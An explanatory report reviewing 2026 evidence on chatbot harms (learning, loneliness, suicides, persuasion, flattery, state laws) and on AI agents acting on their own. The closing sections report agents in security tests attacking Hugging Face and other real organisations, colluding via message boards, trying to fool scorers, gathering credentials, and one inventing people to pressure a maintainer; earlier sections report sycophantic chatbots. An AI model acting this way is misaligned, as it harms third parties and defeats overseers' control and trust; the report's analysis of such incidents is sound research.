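The best-known study of chatbots and thinking is one of the weaker ones. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and her colleagues recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays, some with ChatGPT and some without. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and felt least strongly that the essays were their own. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without help, but only 18 people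 took part in that last session.

In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the MIT study for its small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in how it reported its results. Even if the recordings are right, lower brain activity doesn't mean the brain is damaged. To learn whether using a chatbot has weakened people's thinking, researchers have to test them without it.

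A better test is to take the chatbot away and see what people can do. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues did this with roughly 1,000 high school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students did 48% better than the others during practice, then 17% worse in an exam without GPT-4. The team also tried a chatbot that guided students like a tutor instead of giving them answers. That version largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

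*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for the same problem outside an experiment, in millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Its comparison relies on chatbots helping more easily with some problems than others, and on some students working under supervision. It concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Nobody assigned these students to use a chatbot, so the evidence is less direct than Bastani's, but it shows that the effect isn't confined to one experiment.

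Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments on mathematics and reading. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes one in which 585 adults were given problems with fractions. People with an AI assistant did better while they had it. After the researchers removed it, they solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They also skipped more problems, though that difference could have been due to chance.

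Other results are less gloomy. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found immediate benefits from AI help and no later loss of skill. In a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned an unfamiliar software library less well, but the damage seemed to depend on how they used the help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also suggests that the way people use AI matters. Participants played a board game with an AI adviser and then without one. On average the advice left them no better at playing alone, but those who often explained their own reasoning to the adviser did improve. These players may have been keener to learn, so we can't be sure that explaining their reasoning caused the improvement.

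The board game experiment also comes close to testing Thamus's claim that readers would seem wise without being wise. After playing alone, the people who had used the adviser rated their success higher than the control group rated its own, although they had not done reliably better. Students who overestimate their learning in this way have little reason to study more. The people who had scored best with the adviser also tended to score worst without it.

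These experiments mostly show people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one they had. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who solved logic puzzles without help improved a good deal with practice. Those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute when they later worked alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask. Missing out on practice matters most for children, who have the most skills to learn.

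An observational study at several colonoscopy centres suggests that experts may lose skills too. Doctors working without AI detected growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else could explain the drop, such as a change in the mix of patients. Nobody has yet followed schoolchildren for years to see whether those who rely on chatbots reason worse as adults. But the first tests support the fear about chatbots, which was not true of the fear that radio serials would ruin children's nerves.

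### Company from a machine

Sousa's worry that mothers would leave lullabies to the phonograph sounds less far-fetched now that many people use chatbots for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

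Some experiments find that chatbots help lonely people, at least briefly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger, apparently because people felt heard. In a six-week study, students given a wellness chatbot felt better than those without it. But in another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did.

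Chatbots built for therapy have better evidence behind them. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, adults who used one called Therabot saw their symptoms fall more over four weeks than people on a waiting list did. The trial is only weak evidence about companions designed to entertain. There is also little evidence for older people, whom advocates often mention. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials on loneliness with 190 participants in total, and its estimate was too uncertain to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

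The most cited trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Seven of the paper's eleven authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

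The researchers didn't control how long each person talked, though. A bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. Preston had much the same problem with keen radio listeners. Across the whole group, loneliness fell slightly, but so did socialising. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

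Kirk and colleagues solved part of this problem by controlling the chatbot's personality. They altered the inner workings of an AI model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and assigned each person to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap fell to 4 points by the end. Yet people who talked to the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended and became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of conversation did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

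*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included the comparison that Fang's trial lacked. For three weeks, participants either talked to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or played word games. The study found no significant effect of the chatbot on their social health. This offers limited reassurance, because the assigned conversations took only a few minutes a day. People who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot have chosen to, and researchers can't ethically assign a lonely 13-year-old to do the same for a year.

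Studies of people who chose to use AI companions find worse results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports in its subtitle that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction, and *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which users expressed several kinds of distress more often. In these studies it is much harder to rule out that unhappy people seek out companions. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* treats dependence and withdrawal from other people as documented in some groups of users, but says nobody has measured how much harm chatbots cause across a population. Research on social media was in roughly the same position for years.

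### Deaths and delusions

The most serious charge against chatbots is that they lead vulnerable people to kill themselves, as critics once said of Goethe's *Werther*. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 lawsuits in the United States over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children. Unlike Goethe's critics, the families usually have a record of the conversations, but that record does not by itself prove what the lawsuits claim.

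After a 13-year-old Colorado girl named Juliana died by suicide in November 2023, police found conversations on her phone in which Character.AI chatbots had started sexual talk, though she had at first asked them to stop. Her mother believes the resulting shame led to her death. In January 2026 Character.AI settled lawsuits with her family and several others, including the parents of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, but a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.

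Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. NPR reports that he had confided in ChatGPT and that it offered to help write his suicide note. His parents are suing OpenAI, which denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* reports that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards became "less reliable" in longer conversations. No comics publisher ever made such an admission about its product. The fault means that the people who talk to the chatbot most have the weakest protection.

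More recent accusations have been tested less. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they claim ChatGPT led him from the Stoics to dark ideas about life and death, and warned nobody in the 23 days between his asking about suicide and his death. The following month another family sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had helped their 13-year-old daughter plan a suicide, which she did not attempt. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports Google's response that its search products direct people in crisis to real-world help.

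Even if the account of every case is true, we can't tell from these cases how common such harm is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. This figure measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT helped them, harmed them or made no difference.

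About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so among 800 million users we would expect roughly 72,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of those people would have used it shortly before they died. If chatbots raised the number by only 1%, they would cause about 720 more deaths a year, and national statistics would be too crude to show the increase. Chatbots could also prevent that many deaths. We can't tell from the lawsuits or the national totals which is happening.

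Psychiatrists in San Francisco have described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Her case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not that the chatbot alone would have caused one.

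IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two lawsuits that go further and claim that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made the plaintiffs psychotic. No court has ruled on them. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so many of these users were probably already ill. To find out whether chatbots make psychosis more common or more severe, researchers would need to link medical records with AI companies' records of chatbot use.

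### Arguing with an expert

People have long worried that a skilled speaker with a new medium could make the public believe anything. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading chatbots against people who argue competitively or professionally. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text without knowing whether their partner was human, and then rated it again. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations in all.

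Ordinary people shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points more than a non-political chat did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, achieved a shift of 8.3 points, and the chatbots' shift was 4.6 points larger than the debaters'. The researchers then let the debaters study what the AI would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

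The last experiment compared a chatbot with professional fundraisers whose firm had collected money for Save the Children for years. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Those who talked to the fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a chatbot gave 21.3 pence more.

The chatbots seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the chatbots write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People's views tended to shift more when a conversation contained more checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Hackenburg's participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner was giving them inaccurate claims, whereas Glenn Frank had hoped in 1935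 that people listening quietly at home would see through bad arguments.

But when the team went back to participants five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The team could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. A shift of 1.9 points from one conversation could still matter in a close election, or add up if people talk politics with a chatbot every week. Yet the participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and most voters won't talk to a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes.

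Persuasion can also do good. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted at least two months. In later work, Costello found that AI can also persuade people to adopt such theories. The danger depends heavily on who instructs the chatbot, as the danger of radio depended on who controlled the transmitter.

### A text that answers back

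A chatbot can reply to its reader, which Socrates complained a text could not do. It adapts to what that person has just written and may draw on what they wrote months ago. No earlier mass medium could do this. This adaptation to each person also makes chatbots hard to inspect. Nobody can read in advance what a chatbot will write to a particular child, whereas Wertham's critics could read the same comics as the children.

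This could plausibly increase harm. A chatbot can apply an argument for suicide to the user's own life, whereas a reader who took *Werther* as such an argument had to do that himself. According to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Adam Raine's father told Congress that ChatGPT had gone from helping his son with homework to acting as his "suicide coach", and described it as "always validating". *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, suggests that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a person brings to it, for better or worse.

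The best experimental evidence concerns flattery. Myra Cheng and her colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that AI models approve of users' actions about 50% more often than other people do. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and wanted to use it again. This gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery, although OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 because it agreed with users too readily.

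Evidence that other kinds of adaptation do harm is weaker. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots access to past conversations, which did not change how much people liked the chatbots or how engaging they found them. Hackenburg's chatbots gained their advantage by making more claims and making them faster, and in an earlier study his team found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The tutor in Bastani's trial probably worked better because it gave students hints when they had difficulty.

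So a chatbot's ability to answer isn't harmful in itself. Socrates wanted a text that could reply because he expected a good teacher to question and correct the pupil. A chatbot that mostly agrees replies without correcting. Researchers have shown that such agreement can make people more stubborn in a quarrel. It hasn't been proven to make them more likely to become psychotic or take their own lives, but the cases that suggest it does are too serious to dismiss.

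### Rules for children

California has gone furthest in acting on these fears. In 2025 it passed a law requiring chatbots to remind users that they aren't human. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill within hours. That bill would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or talk about sex. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, which OpenAI supported. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a child threatens self-harm.

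The law also requires independent safety audits and yearly risk assessments, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, and a related law bans toys containing chatbots for four years. CBN reports that parents will be able to turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

Research supports some of these rules better than others. The link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation, but OpenAI's admission about long conversations is a good reason to limit them. There is little evidence yet that switching off a chatbot's memory protects anyone. Alerts could save a child whose parents don't know anything is wrong, but a teenager who is afraid of his parents may stop confiding in anyone. Audits are easier to defend because they would produce some of the missing evidence.

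Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns legislators against "moral panic". She wrote the report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank behind the Center for Data Innovation, which published the "tech panic cycle". By her count, American states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. Many copy age checks and bans from social media law, which she considers ineffective. Grady and Castro (2023) advised waiting for the fear to pass, but Ambrose wants parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

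NPR found that the technology industry also had heavy input into many of the state bills, and that some of the laws already in force exempt most of the popular chatbots. Parents in those states may wrongly believe that the law covers the chatbot on their child's phone.

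## Whether AI systems act on their own: the evidence so far

Novels and radio serials are a much poorer guide to AI agents than to chatbots if the agents choose what to do. People claim four differences between AI and earlier media, and events have tested this one most directly, mostly by accident. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute each discovered that agents in their security tests had targeted real organisations or people.

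### How to tell an agent from a medium

A medium carries what people put into it. When a radio station tells its listeners to kill their neighbours, investigators can look for the people who wrote and broadcast the words. An AI agent gets its goal from somebody but picks at least some of the steps itself. If something blocks the obvious route to the goal, the agent tries another, which a printing press can't do.

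Good evidence of agency would be a system that meets an obstacle, finds a way round it that its makers neither supplied nor wanted, and changes its approach again if that fails. Trying another approach isn't quite enough on its own. A satnav finds a new route when a road is closed, but it uses a map and a rule that its makers supplied. Unintended harm isn't enough either. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, far more than he expected, but it could break in only by the few methods he had written into it.

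A system can pass this test without being alive or conscious, and without inventing its own ultimate goals. If an employer tells a salesman to win a contract and he decides to bribe an official, the bribe is still his own idea.

Today's agents write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators rely on these notes when they say an agent "believed" or "wanted" something. The notes may be incomplete or misleading, but the test depends mainly on what the agents did.

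### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, and instructed it to use only one particular weakness. Within days, hundreds of the agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not part of their assignment.

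METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on transcripts from about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

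The trouble began with agents given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, which they hadn't planned. Some agents looked for other ways to succeed and noticed traces of others working in parallel. On 8 July one left a message asking for help where the others could find it, and they began to answer. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board.

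The agents soon found a shortcut to the hidden data. But they had read the published paper about the test, and they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the data and reject anything obtained by cheating. So they tried to fool the scorer. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

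OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in the data they already had. Their mistake is some of the best evidence that they were choosing their own steps, because nobody at OpenAI would have planned an attack on another company to defeat a check that didn't exist.

The agents also changed their plans as they went. When one approach to the scorer failed, they tried others, and one agent sent the rest hundreds of assignments. Some took risks that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents.

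Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email a researcher asking for access to his data, on the grounds that this would manipulate a person. METR searched the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

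OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training. While OpenAI was training a model that contributed to the experimental one, agents increasingly tried to cheat by probing the systems around them, and the training rewarded some of this. OpenAI thinks the message boards grew out of other training that let agents work together. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI therefore helped create the agents' habits without choosing the specific actions that followed from them.

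METR's investigation has serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove unpublished information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without explanation. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because there was too much material for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading, also powered about 5% of the agents involved. METR warns that the model may have made the agents look more innocent or better coordinated than they were. These problems affect the detailed claims about motives much more than the main facts, since Hugging Face detected the break-in itself.

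### Three organisations and a software project

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests. The models often mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

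This is weaker evidence of agency than the Hugging Face attack, because the models used access that people had left open. When they found signs that the targets were real, they responded in different ways, none of which anyone at Anthropic had chosen. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing booby-trapped software on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. Its software ran on 15 real systems. A newer, unreleased model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

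The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which it counted 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
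|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about one in five of Mythos 5's runs. But most of the 19 actions were part of a single effort by one agent, so they weren't independent. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the real person who had to approve the code, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, and none of its agents tried to escape the part of AISI's network that contained them.

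Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

AISI is not sure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The answer matters a lot for judging their character, if they have one, but less for deciding whether they act on their own. Someone who invents a false identity to get past an obstacle is still choosing what to do, even if he thinks he is playing a game.

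### How much of this did people do?

People made all three incidents possible. They set the goals, and they ran the models without some of the usual safeguards in order to measure what they could do. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI hadn't told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

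Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realize its importance. OpenAI has since found that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

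None of this looks much like a machine rebellion. Anthropic saw no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and thinks its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. That is hard to believe of AISI, which has no model to sell, or of Hugging Face, which announced the break-in five days before OpenAI identified the intruder.

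Talk of rogue agents can hide the people responsible, as Luccioni and LaCroix complain. But people can be responsible for what an agent does on its own. If a man leaves his gate open and his dog bites a passer-by, he is to blame because he knew that dogs walk through open gates. A printing press needs no such precaution because it doesn't act on its own. The safeguards that OpenAI and AISI wish they had used, such as software that monitors an agent's reasoning and stops it if it strays, would be pointless for a machine that only carried messages.

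The sceptics have a stronger case about how common such behaviour is. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and these were hacking tests, so we can't use them to estimate what an agent will do when someone asks it to book a flight. But the Hugging Face attack suggests that rare behaviour can spread quickly when agents can communicate. One agent found a way into the company's systems, and within hours hundreds of others had stopped what they were doing to help.

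### AI that helps to build AI

It is harder to measure how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how far this has gone at one company. In 2023 its engineers were beginning to copy short pieces of code from a chatbot. Now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic places the next stage, in which agents build and train their own successors, at an unspecified future date and says it might increase the risk of losing control.

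In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to its software as they had between 2021 and 2024, but this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher at Anthropic could do. He assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Even if each member of a research team gets twice as much done, the team may not make discoveries twice as fast, for example if they have to share the same computers for experiments. The Decoder reports that the new bottleneck at Anthropic is people checking the code.

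Companies' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their research need outside checks. METR reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that it is hard to get reliable answers by surveying staff. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out when such a speed-up would keep itself going. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues show that it might not. Better methods let a company train an equally capable model with less computing power, and by one measure methods improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. More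 capable models help researchers find better methods, but good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

In their model, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or computers only if a 1% improvement in methods makes further improvements arrive more than 1% faster. The total effect has two parts:

*direct effect of better methods + (effect of methods on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1*

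Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, because past discoveries help somewhat with new ones. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in methods raises capability by 0.5%, and that each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so progress gradually slows unless people add more resources. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the total would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.1, and progress would speed up even without more resources.

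These numbers are invented, but the economists also make a rough estimate from real data, using Epoch AI's index of model capability. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since companies began using coding agents, the figure has been about 9%. These gains compound, so over ten points, gains of 9% multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 for gains of 15%.

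So AI research doesn't appear to have reached the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising lately, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon. They call the estimate very uncertain, partly because AI companies don't publish the most useful data, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. Crossing the threshold also wouldn't necessarily lead to an explosion. A shortage of computers, data or human judgment could slow progress again, and AI might get much better at improving AI without getting equally good at everything else.

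### Why this is not yet loss of control

OpenAI's agents pass the test for agency. They ran into obstacles, got round them in ways that OpenAI had tried to prevent, and changed their plans when something didn't work. AISI's worst case is also evidence of agency, and Anthropic's incidents are less clear evidence. The claim that AI systems only carry what people put into them no longer holds, at least when a capable model has tools and a lot of time. AI can pursue a goal, and that was enough to harm Hugging Face, even if Andreessen is right that AI is no more alive than a toaster.

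The goals still came from people. Hundreds of agents attacked a company because they were trying to pass a test. But some drifted far from their assignments and began to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One said it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Power is useful for almost any goal, so an agent can start gathering it without having a strange ultimate goal.

People could also still stop the agents, but only once they noticed what the agents were doing. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert, and OpenAI started shutting its tests down on 19 July. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training at OpenAI since May. In the six days after Hugging Face shut them out, they gained full administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

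There is little sign that the agents used those days to make themselves hard to shut down, as more capable ones might have. METR found many attempts to fool automated checks, but only rare and weak signs of hiding from people. Some agents also volunteered to wreck their own runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to survive. They were also clumsy. They got in each other's way, and one dropped its objections to an attack because another agent had written "GO".

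We don't know whether the next generation of AI systems will have the same weaknesses. METR has called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include which parts of training produced the behaviour, whether the company's remedies deal with the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
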